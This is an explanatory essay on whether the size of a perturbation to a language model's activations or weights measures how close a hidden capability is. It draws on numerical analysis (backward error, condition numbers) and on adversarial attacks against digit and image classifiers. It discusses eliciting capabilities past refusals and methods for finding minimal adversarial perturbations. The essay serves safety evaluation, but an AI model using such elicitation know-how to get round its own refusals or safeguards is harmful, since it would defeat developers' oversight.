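# Perturbation size as a measure of latent capabilities in language models

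## What a latent capability is and what it means to be close to one

A latent capability is a skill or knowledge that an AI model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. The idea became practical for language models when developers noticed that a model that failed at a task could often do it after a modest change. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced the programming model Codex, defines a model as capable of a task if people can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, by training it further on much less data than the original training used, or by "model surgery".

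If a small change is enough to bring out a capability, the capability may have been close, and the size of the change may measure how close. This depends on what "close" means and how one measures size. People who test models for dangerous skills would like such a measure, because a model that lacks a piece of dangerous knowledge can give the same answers as one that has it but refuses to share it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

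### Activations, weights and norms

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from its old vector and the vectors of the tokens before it. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation, and it often contains 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a score for each token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token.

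Each layer computes new vectors from old ones using the model's weights, which are parameters learned in training. A model may have billions of them. After training, the weights stay the same for every prompt, while the activations differ from one prompt to the next. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a chosen dataset. A perturbation is any change, chosen or random, that someone adds to the activations or weights. For instance, an experimenter can add a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the activations during generation to shift the model's behaviour.

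Measuring how small a perturbation is requires a norm, a rule that assigns a single size to a vector. The usual choice is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Another is the size of the largest entry. These can give very different results. A vector of 4,096 ones and a vector with one entry of 64 and zeros elsewhere both have Euclidean length 64, but their largest entries are 1 and 64. Since activations in one model may be ten times longer than in another, researchers often report relative size, the norm of the perturbation divided by the norm of what they add it to. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses a dimensionless strength of this kind for steering vectors.

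### Having a skill and showing it

A latent capability is a skill that a model has but does not show. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, borrow an account of having a skill from the philosophy of human abilities: a model can do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". This account has to distinguish competence from performance, since failure under one prompt does not prove that the competence is missing. It also has to exclude coincidental success. A model instructed to output 57 for every question will give the correct sum of 23 and 34, but that is no evidence that it can do arithmetic.

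A serious worry is that a perturbation can produce correct answers from a model that lacks the skill. For example, a perturbation strong enough to force the tokens of "57" would make a model that cannot add answer correctly whenever the sum is 57. An eliciting perturbation is one after which a stated behaviour appears at a stated rate. It is evidence of a latent skill only to the extent that it does not supply the answer.

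There is no agreed line between latent and absent capabilities. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, count a capability as latent if steering or prompting brings it out and as absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. The Codex definition is broader and includes capabilities that light fine-tuning brings out. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a third conception, under which a model can add if any circuit inside it can add, even if that circuit is never active. Under the Codex definition, at least, whether a capability is latent depends on how much less data counts as "much less", so a good measure of distance would settle a conceptual question as well as a practical one.

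### The concept-space experiments

The clearest early demonstration of a latent skill used image generators. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models to draw circles in 32-by-32-pixel images. Diffusion models produce images by removing noise step by step. Each prompt was a short vector giving the circle's colour and size. The training data contained 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. To draw one, a model had to combine two properties that never appeared together in training.

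The experimenters saved copies of each model during training and tried to get small blue circles from every copy in three ways. They used the ordinary prompt, an exaggerated prompt that requested a stronger blue than the training data contained, and a change to the model's internal encoding of the prompt. For the third, they added a component along the direction for "blue" and subtracted a component along the direction for "large". A separately trained classifier evaluated the pictures.

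In all five independent runs, the internal intervention and the exaggerated prompt began to work at about 6,000 training steps. Ordinary prompts reached nearly 100 percent accuracy at around 8,000 steps in some runs and failed in the others. Park and colleagues then took the prompt-encoding module from the end of a successful run and put it into earlier copies of the model. Copies from about step 6,000 onward produced small blue circles, as with the other interventions, which suggests that later training mostly connected the prompt to a skill the model already had. With photographs of celebrities, interventions on the internals brought out the combination missing from training, women wearing hats, from about 500,000 steps, but ordinary prompts still did not produce it after two million.

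The result is persuasive because the same interventions failed on copies from before step 6,000, so the added vectors did not produce small blue circles by themselves. The team tried sixteen combinations of strengths for the internal intervention but did not look for the weakest one that worked. The experiments therefore show when a hidden skill arrived without measuring its distance. They also cover only two or three simple visual properties, a limitation the authors point out.

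Something similar holds for reasoning in language models, with complications. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared base models, which have only had their initial training on text, with "thinking" models derived from them, which work through problems at length. They optimised between 5 and 15 steering vectors per base model, each for one kind of reasoning step, and added them at selected tokens. The steered base model closed about 76 percent of the gap in mathematics when the thinking model had been trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful answers. It closed only 11 percent when the thinking model had learned by imitating a stronger model's written solutions. So few vectors, applied in the reinforcement learning cases to roughly 5 to 12 percent of tokens, can hardly contain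 the answers. But the thinking model chose where to apply them, so the base model had help.

An internal representation does not guarantee a behaviour either. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a direction computed from a base model's activations makes the model's reasoning-finetuned version backtrack and reconsider, but has no such effect when added to the base model.

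### Three kinds of closeness

When an evaluator says that a chat model is close to helping with a crime, they may mean that the model knows how to help and that its refusal would be easy to overcome. This is a claim about propensity, which is what a model tends to do as opposed to what it is able to do. The evaluator may instead mean that the model does not yet know how to help but would have to learn very little to do so. The claim may also be about people, meaning that someone who wanted this help could get it easily.

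Capability and propensity vary separately. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' propensity to misuse dangerous capabilities with their ratings on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and found the two largely unrelated. Propensity can also distort the results of ability tests. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured traits such as risk aversion and the tendency to make claims about subjects one knows nothing about, and found that these traits predicted differences in task performance among models of similar capability. Fine-tuning can change what a model does without removing the older skill. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) studied small models trained on artificial tasks and described the new behaviour as a "wrapper". After the experimenters removed the wrapper, the models did well at the original task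 again.

The difficulty of eliciting a capability differs from the size of the perturbation because it depends on who is trying. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the European Union's code of practice for AI developers as requiring evaluators to use elicitation methods that match what potential misusers could do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, lists external tools and careful prompts among the means of elicitation. Neither document's approach to elicitation has much to do with the length of a vector. Somebody with only a chat window cannot directly change the activations by even 1 percent, but somebody who holds the weights may find it easy to fine-tune the model, which can change every weight at once.

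A small eliciting perturbation could reflect a weak refusal or a skill almost learned, and the number alone does not tell which.

### The smallest eliciting perturbation

Let d be a vector added to the activations at layer ℓ, and let t be a rate, say half of all prompts in a test set. The smallest eliciting perturbation has size

δ(t, ℓ) = min ‖d‖, over all d such that adding d at layer ℓ makes the behaviour appear at rate t or more.

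The definition leaves the experimenter to choose the norm, the layer, the token positions, the prompts, and how to judge whether the behaviour appeared. The experimenter must also specify whether a single d has to work for all prompts or each prompt can have its own, since vectors tailored to individual prompts can be shorter. In a large network, a search gives only an upper bound on the minimum length of d, because it may miss a shorter vector.

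The idea is older than its use on language models. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) defined the same quantity for image classifiers as the shortest vector that changes a given image's label when added to the image. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) derives exact formulas for the smallest weight change that produces a prescribed output, assuming that parts of the network are locally invertible. It also derives cruder lower bounds for networks in general. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) uses the inverse ratio, measuring how much safety a model loses per unit of perturbation.

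Suppose a behaviour appears when a linear score of the activation reaches zero, and the score is now −3. The margin, which is the distance from the score to the threshold, is then 3. Suppose also that the gradient, the vector of rates at which the score changes with each entry of the activation, has norm 0.5. Adding a perturbation d to the activation raises the score by the inner product of the gradient and d. This increase is at most 0.5 × ‖d‖, and it reaches that maximum only when d points along the gradient. The shortest d that produces the behaviour therefore has norm 3 / 0.5 = 6. If the activation has norm 100, the relative size of the perturbation is 6 percent.

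The distance of 6 depends on both the score's margin from its threshold and the norm of the gradient. A gradient of norm 5 would have reduced the distance to 0.6 without moving the score any closer to its threshold. A short distance may therefore mean a small margin or only a sensitive network. Numerical analysts distinguish the two using backward error and condition number.

A push in a random direction moves the score much less than one in the best direction. The squared entries of a unit vector sum to 1, so in 4,096 dimensions they average 1/4,096, and a random unit vector's component along any chosen direction is typically the square root of that, 1/64. A random push of norm 6 therefore moves the score by about 0.05 instead of 3, and half the time in the wrong direction. Moving the score by 3 would typically take a random push of norm 64 × 6 = 384, nearly four times the activation's norm.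 A real network would hardly stay linear, or coherent, under a push that large.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that this factor, the square root of the number of dimensions, also applies to nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between the classes is nearly flat. They also showed that if one can choose the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions out of n, the factor falls to √(n/m), which is 10 when m is 1 percent of n. On four image classifiers, with subspaces as small as 1 percent of the dimensions, the measured distances exceeded this prediction by at most 10 percent on average. Language models seem to have a related structure. According to *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), the later layers respond strongly to only a few directions in activation space, and these directions change with the context.

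### Four tests

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls a capability a construct, meaning something that can't be measured directly the way height can. Psychologists have long had this problem with personality, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) sets out the checks they developed: a measure should agree with measures of similar things, and only with those, and it should predict later performance. Adapted to perturbation size and its geometry, these checks become four questions.

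1. Does the number survive a change of units?
2. Does the chosen perturbation beat a random one of the same size?
3. Does the number separate models known to have the skill from models known to lack it?
4. Does it predict anything that somebody measured independently?

The measured size of a weight change depends on how the network's weights are scaled. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) considers networks whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 does not change the function such a network computes. But a change to the second layer's weights that had size 1 before the rescaling now has size 0.1, with the same effect. Dividing the size of the change by the norm of that layer's weights corrects for this, but not for a rescaling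 that uses a different factor for each hidden unit, which also leaves the function unchanged.

If random noise of the same size produces the behaviour as often as the chosen vector does, the effect reflects the model's general fragility and isn't specific to that vector. When Venhoff and colleagues replaced their steering vectors with random ones of equal norm, the two models they tested did worse than with no steering. But outperforming random vectors is only weak evidence that a vector corresponds to a skill. In 4,096 dimensions, the best direction changes any linear score about 64 times as much as a typical random direction of the same size, even if the score corresponds to no skill.

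Comparing known cases requires more, because someone must already know whether the model has the skill, usually because they put it in or kept it out. The early copies of the circle-drawing models nearly meet this requirement. The reasoning models do not. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the 11 percent for imitation-trained models may mean either that the base models lack some of the skills or that the vectors were not good enough to find them.

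Testing whether perturbation size is predictive requires an outcome measured outside the perturbation experiment, such as the number of fine-tuning examples needed to bring out the skill. The circle-drawing results suggest that prediction may be hard. Interventions inside the model brought out the skill at about the same training step in all five runs, but ordinary prompts later worked in only some of them, so the step at which interventions first worked did not predict whether prompts ever would.

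## A linear system, where distance and sensitivity are tied by a theorem

Numerical analysis, the study of how computers solve mathematical problems with rounded numbers, includes a case where the size of a small change provably measures closeness. That case is a system of linear equations, Ax = b, where A is a square table of coefficients, called a matrix, x lists the unknowns, and b lists the right-hand sides. A matrix is singular if its equations have no unique solution, as when two of the equations are identical.

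### Forward and backward error

During the Second World War, the British mathematician James Wilkinson solved twelve such equations on a desk calculator, working to ten decimal digits. According to Hammarling and Higham, the coefficients of the last reduced equation had four leading zeros, so Wilkinson expected at most six correct figures in the answer. When he substituted the answer into the original equations, he was surprised to find that the two sides agreed to all ten figures. After the war, he saw the same result at the National Physical Laboratory with eighteen equations that he solved with Alan Turing and two other colleagues.

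There are two errors here. Let y be a computed solution and x the true one. The forward error is the difference between them, usually in relative terms, ‖y − x‖ / ‖x‖. The backward error is the smallest relative change to A and b that would make y exactly right. In symbols, it is the smallest ε for which some ΔA and Δb satisfy

(A + ΔA)y = b + Δb, with ‖ΔA‖ ≤ ε‖A‖ and ‖Δb‖ ≤ ε‖b‖.

Here, the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Wilkinson's answer had a forward error of perhaps one part in a million and a backward error of about one part in ten billion.

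Finding the backward error looks like a search over all possible changes, but Rigal and Gaches (1967), in *On the compatibility of a given solution with the data*, reduced it to a formula:

η(y) = ‖b − Ay‖ / (‖A‖ ‖y‖ + ‖b‖).

The numerator is the size of the residual r = b − Ay, the amount by which y misses the right-hand sides. Any changes that make y exact must satisfy ΔA y − Δb = r. If the changes have relative size ε, the left side has size at most ε(‖A‖ ‖y‖ + ‖b‖), so ε cannot be smaller than the formula gives. Changes can reach this limit if they are chosen so that ΔA y and −Δb both point along r. The formula doesn't contain the true solution x, so one can compute the backward error without knowing it.

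The system Ax = b, where A has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) and b = (2, 2.01), has the true solution (1, 1). If a program returns (2, 0), the forward error is 100 percent. But A times (2, 0) is (2, 2), so the residual is only (0, 0.01), and the backward error is 0.01 / (2.005 × 2 + 2.836), or about 0.15 percent. Changing the lower-left coefficient from 1 to 1.00293 and the second right-hand side from 2.01 to 2.00586 makes (2, 0) an exact solution.

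The condition number connects the two errors. It is the worst-case ratio of relative output change to relative input change, for small changes. Nicholas Higham's *What Is Backward Error?* (2020) gives the rule of thumb that the forward error is at most roughly the condition number times the backward error. If only A changes, the condition number is κ(A) = ‖A‖ ‖A⁻¹‖, where the inverse A⁻¹ turns b back into x. If b may change too, the condition number lies between κ(A) and 2κ(A), as Desmond Higham's *Condition Numbers and Their Condition Numbers* (1995) explains. In the example, κ(A) is about 402, and the condition number for changes to both A and b is about 804. Multiplying 804 by the backward error gives 1.17, so the rule allows a forward error of up to about 117 percent. The actual forward error is 100 percent. For Wilkinson's twelve equations, a condition number near 10,000 would explain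 how ten good figures became six.

### The nearest singular matrix

The number κ(A) also gives a distance: the relative distance from A to the nearest singular matrix is exactly 1/κ(A).

This follows from how A acts on vectors of length 1. It turns the sphere they form into an ellipsoid whose half-axes have lengths equal to the singular values of A, from the longest, σ₁, to the shortest, σₙ. The largest stretch is σ₁, so ‖A‖ = σ₁. The inverse stretches the shortest half-axis the most, by a factor of 1/σₙ, so ‖A⁻¹‖ = 1/σₙ and κ(A) = σ₁/σₙ. If A + E is singular, it sends some vector v of length 1 to zero, so Ev = −Av. Since Av has length at least σₙ, E has norm at least σₙ. A change that removes only the shortest half-axis has norm exactly σₙ, so the smallest change that makes A singular, relative to ‖A‖, is σₙ/σ₁ = 1/κ(A).

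The example matrix has singular values of about 2.005 and 0.00499. Their ratio is 402, so the nearest singular matrix is about 0.25 percent away. The rows of that singular matrix are approximately (0.9975, 1.0025) and (1.0025, 1.0075).

For a linear system, knowing either the condition number or the distance gives the other. This is a real theorem because the two quantities are defined separately. The condition number describes how the solution responds to tiny changes in A, and one can find it without considering singular matrices. The distance describes how far A must change before the system has no unique solution.

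In 1987 James Demmel extended the result, up to constant factors, to eigenvalues and eigenvectors, the zeros of polynomials and a problem in control engineering. In each case the distance is measured to the nearest ill-posed problem, one with an infinite condition number. Demmel's explanation was that the condition number κ in these cases changes at a rate roughly proportional to κ², so 1/κ changes at a roughly constant rate. The sensitivity measured at one point can therefore be used to estimate the distance to the point where 1/κ reaches zero and κ becomes infinite. In *The probability that a numerical analysis problem is difficult* (1988), Demmel used the geometry that these problems share to derive the distribution of the condition number of a random matrix.

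Even for matrices, the theorem holds only with a suitable norm. Desmond Higham shows that the reciprocal rule fails for the Frobenius norm, the Euclidean length of a matrix's entries listed as one vector, which is an obvious choice for measuring changes to a network's weights. Replacing a single 1 with 0 makes the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, singular. If the matrix has 4,096 rows, its norm is 64 and the change has size 1, or 1.6 percent of the norm. The identity matrix's condition number in this norm is 1, so the reciprocal rule would put the nearest singular matrix 100 percent away.

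### A condition number that disappears

The matrix of the equations x₁ = b₁ and 10⁻⁶ x₂ = b₂ has 1 and 10⁻⁶ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so κ is a million and the nearest singular matrix is one part in a million away. Yet solving the system takes only one division. If the second equation states a length in kilometres, rewriting it in millimetres multiplies both sides by a million. The matrix becomes the identity and κ falls to 1, but the solution is the same. The tiny distance came from comparing the coefficient 10⁻⁶ with the 1 in the other equation, even though the two equations share no unknowns.

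The usual remedy is to measure changes componentwise, comparing each entry's change with that entry alone. A reader of Nicholas Higham's *What Is a Condition Number?* (2020) who asked about this kind of diagonal matrix got the same answer. In the system above, a 1 percent componentwise change turns 10⁻⁶ into at most 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, and only a change of 100 percent makes the matrix singular, whatever the units. The backward error also has a componentwise version. Oettli and Prager showed in 1964 that it equals the largest ratio of an entry of the residual, in absolute value, to the matching entry of |A||y| + |b|. Higham and Higham point out in *Backward Error and Condition of Structured Linear Systems* (1992) that rescaling the equations or the unknowns does not change this number.

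The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) passes this test. Lowering both diagonal entries and raising the other two by about 0.25 percent each makes it singular, and no smaller percentage change does. The matrix is therefore close to singular whatever units of measurement are used. A componentwise measure of weight changes in a network would likewise stay the same when a single hidden unit is rescaled, because rescaling multiplies each weight and its change by the same factor.

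Componentwise measures also have drawbacks. An entry of exactly zero can never change, which makes sense for an image's blank background but less obviously for an activation that happens to be zero. The componentwise distance to the nearest singular matrix has no formula, and Rump (1997) notes in *Bounds for the Componentwise Distance to the Nearest Singular Matrix* that computing it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

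A problem can also be very sensitive without being close to an ill-posed one. A least squares problem has more equations than unknowns, and its solution is the best compromise among them. Rump (1999), in *Ill-conditionedness needs not be componentwise near to ill-posedness for least squares problems*, constructed a matrix with four rows and three columns for which the solution can be made arbitrarily sensitive to small percentage changes in the entries, yet no percentage change below 100 makes the problem ill-posed. Applying the reciprocal rule to the sensitivity alone would therefore underestimate the distance to ill-posedness by an arbitrarily large factor.

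The parts of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, show the same dependence on norms. In *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) derive condition numbers for the step that rescales an activation to a standard length before the next computation. If the step treats all entries alike, its condition number in Euclidean length is 1, so a 1 percent change in the input changes the output by at most 1 percent. If changes are measured by the largest entry instead, their formula gives a condition number of about 32 for an activation with one entry of 64 and 4,095 entries of 1. Such lopsided activations are common enough in language models that the paper analyses them separately, as "massive outliers".

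### From a matrix to a behaviour

An eliciting perturbation is much like a backward error, with the output someone wants in place of the output a program returned. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, make the same substitution for an image classifier. For a behaviour that appears when a score g of the activation h reaches zero, the shortest perturbation has, to first order, the relative size

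|g(h)| / (‖∇g(h)‖ ‖h‖),

where ∇g is the gradient. The general formula for the relative condition number in *What Is a Condition Number?* becomes, for such a score, ‖h‖ ‖∇g(h)‖ / |g(h)|. Each is the reciprocal of the other.

In the earlier example, with a score of −3, the relative distance was 0.06, so the condition number is about 17. A 1 percent change to the activation can move the score by 0.5, which is 17 percent of its value, and a 6 percent change can move it by 100 percent. The reciprocal rule holds here simply because a score reaches zero when it changes by 100 percent of its value, so it is not a discovery like the result about singular matrices.

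So a condition number of 17 means both that the behaviour is near and that the score is fragile, and the two can't be separated using that number alone. Reporting the margin and the gradient separately is of limited help, because the scale of a score is arbitrary. Multiplying g by ten raises the margin from 3 to 30 and the gradient's norm from 0.5 to 5 without changing the model's behaviour. Judging whether a margin is small requires a scale from outside the formula, such as how much the score varies between ordinary prompts.

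The usual condition number is useless if one observes only whether the behaviour appears. Cucker (2014), in *A Theory of Complexity, Condition and Roundoff*, explains that for a problem with yes-or-no answers it is infinite on the boundary between the answers and zero everywhere else, since a tiny change to the input either flips the answer or does nothing. Jim Renegar's solution was to define the condition number of such a problem as the reciprocal of the relative distance to the boundary. This is reasonable, but it makes the link between distance and sensitivity true by definition, so a measurement of the distance is no longer independent evidence about anything else.

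The first-order formula can also be badly wrong, unlike the theorem for matrices. Suppose a model produces a behaviour with probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), a logistic function of a single number z, and that the threshold is p = 0.5, or z = 0. At z = −6 the true distance is 6. The formula gives 6 if the score is z, but about 202 if the score is p − 0.5, because the logistic curve is so flat at that point. Both scores describe the same model and have the same threshold. Demmel's problems avoid this error because the rate of change of their condition numbers is controlled everywhere, but nothing comparable holds for networks in general.

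In *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) define the condition number of a whole neural network in the same way. They expect limited change in the output as long as the relative perturbation stays below the reciprocal of the condition number. This does not imply that the output changes dramatically just beyond that size.

### How small is small

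To judge whether 0.15 percent, the backward error of the wrong solution (2, 0), is large or small, numerical analysts would compare it with the uncertainty already in the data. If a backward error is no larger than that uncertainty, *What Is Backward Error?* says the computed answer "is as good a solution as can be expected".

Suppose the coefficients of the example came from measurements rounded to two decimals, so that each could be off by 0.005. The changes that make (2, 0) exact are 0.00293 and 0.00414, so the data are compatible with both (2, 0) and (1, 1). They are also compatible with the nearest singular matrix, whose entries differ from the stated ones by about 0.0025, so we couldn't tell from the data whether the system has a unique solution. If the measurements were accurate to six decimals, (2, 0) would be wrong. The backward error, the condition number and the distance are the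 same in both cases, and only the accuracy of the data differs.

It isn't obvious what should play this part for a language model. A measured coefficient approximates a true value that nobody knows exactly, whereas a model's weights are known exactly and don't approximate anything. A perturbation can therefore be small only in the sense that changes of its size occur anyway when people run, compress, adapt or question the model.

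Rounding is the easiest of these to quantify. Language models often compute in a format called BF16. Budzinskiy and colleagues show that rounding in this format can change a number by up to 2⁻⁸ of its value, about 0.4 percent. *TTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for finding faults in the training of large models, reports that the relative errors in a GPT model's activations stayed within a small multiple of the format's precision in tests with up to 128 layers, so the errors did not build up much through the layers. A 6 percent perturbation is about 15 times the largest single rounding error, so it is not small by this standard.

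Developers compress models by storing them in coarser formats to save memory, and Budzinskiy and colleagues treat this as another form of rounding. In a format with three bits after the leading digit instead of BF16's seven, the error can be as large as 2⁻⁴, or about 6 percent, slightly more than the distance in the example. By size alone, the change needed to produce the behaviour would then be within the error that compressing the activations might introduce.

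But judging rounding errors by size alone overstates their danger, because they aren't directed at changing the score, and a random perturbation moves the score far less than the most effective perturbation of the same size. Worst-case bounds in numerical analysis deliberately ignore this difference, and Budzinskiy and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are conservative compared with average-case bounds. Someone chooses the direction of an eliciting perturbation, so the fair comparison is between how far it moves the score and how far rounding does.

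Ordinary fine-tuning would be the natural standard for judging the size of changes to the weights. A company that adapts a model to answer questions about its products changes the weights by a measurable amount, and a smaller change that elicits the behaviour is within the range of routine use. But comparing sizes may understate the danger, because training follows a gradient. If the new data are at all related to the behaviour, even a short run may move the weights directly toward it.

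Varied prompts are the closest parallel to uncertain data, since people word the same request differently and each wording produces a different activation. Suppose two wordings typically give activations 10 apart, and the shortest perturbation that elicits the behaviour has norm 6. The perturbation is smaller than the typical difference between wordings, but if neither wording elicits the behaviour, most of that difference probably lies in directions that don't affect the score. The spread of the score itself is more useful. If scores are roughly normally distributed across wordings with a standard deviation of 1, a margin of 3 implies that about one wording in 740 should elicit the behaviour without any perturbation. An evaluator can check this by prompting the model with many different wordings.

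## A digit classifier, where every image lies close to a wrong answer

Networks that classify handwritten digits are small enough for the methods of numerical analysis to apply almost directly. The standard dataset, MNIST, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 for the black background to 1 for the white strokes. Beerens and Higham trained a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, one score for each digit. The network labels each image with the highest-scoring digit and is correct on 97 percent of the test images.

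Researchers have known since 2013 that a small, well-chosen change to an image can make such a network give a wrong label. In *Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis* (2021), Beuzeville, Boudier and colleagues treated the search for such a change as a backward error problem. If F is the network, x the image and ŷ a set of scores in which the wrong digit has the highest score, the problem is to find the smallest Δx for which F(x + Δx) = ŷ.

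### The shortest change to an image

For small changes, F(x + Δx) is roughly F(x) + JΔx. Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives with 10 rows and 784 columns that gives the rate at which each score changes with each pixel. Writing y for the current scores F(x), the problem becomes JΔx = ŷ − y. This is a linear system with ten equations and 784 unknowns, so it usually has infinitely many solutions. The shortest is

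Δx = J⁺(ŷ − y),

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J, the matrix that picks out the shortest solution of such a system. Many different score vectors put the digit 8 first, so a second minimisation chooses the ŷ that makes Δx shortest. If the current label is the only one the 8 has to overtake, the length of Δx is the gap between the two scores divided by the norm of that gap's gradient, the same formula as for a single score reaching its threshold.

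This solution is optimal for the linear approximation but not for the network. Beerens and Higham therefore treated Δx as a direction and looked for the smallest multiple of it that changed the network's label. They found much shorter changes by taking about 30 small steps and recomputing J after each one.

*Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2022) gives distances for a different MNIST network, a small convolutional one, which applies the same filters across the whole image. On 500 test images, the median Euclidean distance to a wrong label was 1.22. Changing a single pixel from black to white is a distance of 1. A change of 1.22 spread evenly over all 784 pixels would alter each by about 4 percent of the range from black to white.

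Training on adversarial images increased the median distance, to 2.53 when the changes used in training were measured by Euclidean length and to 1.55 when they were measured by their largest entry. The measured increase also depended on the search method. Five methods gave medians between 1.22 and 1.31 on the ordinary network, but between 1.44 and 2.41 on the network trained with the largest-entry measure. The median rose 16 percent, from 1.24 to 1.44, with the method that was most effective on that network, and nearly doubled, from 1.28 to 2.41, with the least effective one.

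### Changing only the ink

A change with a small Euclidean length can still look unnatural. DeepFool, an established search method, left grey smears on the background when Beerens and Higham used it to make the network label a 7 as an 8. They also tried the componentwise approach from linear systems, which minimises the largest fraction by which any pixel changes and so leaves the black background untouched. If D is the diagonal matrix of pixel values, then Δx = Dv, and the problem is to minimise the largest entry of v subject to JDv = ŷ − y.

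The resulting images were conspicuous in another way, because large areas of the strokes turned grey. The measure counts only the largest fractional change, so changing every stroke pixel by that fraction gives the same size as changing one. A compromise that left the background alone but minimised the Euclidean length of the change worked better. With this method, the 7 that the classifier labelled "8" looks like a 7 written with a blotchy pen.

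The restriction also affects which wrong digit is nearest. For images of a 9, the shortest unrestricted change led to a 7 in 42 percent of cases and to a 4 in 23 percent. With the background fixed, the shortest change led to a 4 in 63 percent of cases and to a 7 in 24 percent. Beerens and Higham attribute this to the fact that the restricted method can only remove ink, and one common way of writing a 4 looks like a 9 with the top of its loop missing. An 8 was the nearest wrong label for only 2 or 3 percent of the 7s under either method, so the 8 in their main example was close but probably not the closest.

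Even a comparison between two networks can depend on which pixels are allowed to change. When any pixel could change, it took larger changes to fool a convolutional network with 99 percent accuracy than to fool the original network. With the background fixed, most images were as vulnerable as they had been with the original network.

### What the condition numbers predicted

For a linear system, the condition number gives the distance to the nearest singular matrix. Beerens and Higham tested whether a network's condition number says anything similar about the distance to a wrong label. They used a normwise and a componentwise version:

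μ₂(x) = ‖J‖ ‖x‖ / ‖F(x)‖ and μ∞(x) = ‖ |J| x ‖∞ / ‖F(x)‖∞,

where |J| is J with its minus signs removed and ‖·‖∞ is the size of the largest entry. On 1,000 correctly classified images, a larger μ₂ did tend to go with a shorter change, but the correlation was only −0.52. A straight-line fit would therefore explain about 27 percent of the variation in distance. For μ∞ the correlations were −0.33 and −0.34, depending on the search method. Beerens and Higham suggest that the componentwise changes are larger, which makes the linear approximation worse.

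I would expect a weak relationship anyway, because neither formula contains the margin between the top two scores.

Adding 100 to all ten scores leaves every label and boundary unchanged, but it makes ‖F(x)‖ much larger and both condition numbers much smaller. Beerens and Higham found that realistic adversarial changes were very likely to exist for any image, so they treat the condition number only as a possible guide to which images are more vulnerable.

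Larger networks are no safer. In *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023) applied DeepFool to AlexNet and VGG-19, two older networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Over 16,500 photographs, the changes needed to alter the label averaged about 0.1 percent of the photograph's norm, and the smallest for AlexNet was about 10⁻⁸ of the norm. They also measured amplification, the relative change in the output divided by the relative change in the input. For AlexNet this was at most 651, so a change of 10⁻⁸ altered the scores by less than one part in 100,000. That photograph was close to a wrong label because its top two scores must have been nearly tied already. The network's sensitivity mattered more for an average photograph, which had an amplification of about 100.

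### A 7 with no hidden 8

A person looking at the 7 that the network labels 8 sees a 7 in uneven ink. The network can recognise an 8, but the perturbation shifts the ten scores until the one for 8 is the largest, without drawing an 8. Whoever runs the search picks the target label in advance, and it can be any of the ten. A short distance therefore means that an output is easy to reach, but is not evidence that the content it normally stands for is present. Similarly, a small perturbation that makes a language model begin its answer with "Yes, here is how" would not show that the model can give correct instructions.

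Comparing adversarial changes with random ones does not expose the problem. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, found a small adversarial change for each image and then tried 2,000 random changes up to a fixed multiple of its size. They trained classifiers to tell apart pairs of categories from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At up to five times the adversarial size, at least one random change altered the classifier's answer on about 2.6 percent of the vulnerable test images, and at up to ten times on about 41 percent. For two ImageNet networks, whose inputs have 150,528 numbers instead of 3,072, random changes up to ten times the adversarial size succeeded on only 2.5 and 1.4 percent.

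Sutton and colleagues proved that near a flat boundary, the chance that a random change crosses it falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. The measured crossing rates are higher than a perfectly flat boundary would allow, so some boundaries must curve, or some images must have had shorter adversarial changes that the search missed. In either case, the adversarial changes were far more effective than random ones but revealed no skill.

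### One perturbation for a whole new task

Forcing a label is easy partly because the experimenter already knows which label to force. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) attempted something harder in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*. They looked for a single perturbation that would make a classifier perform a different task, including on images not used to find the perturbation.

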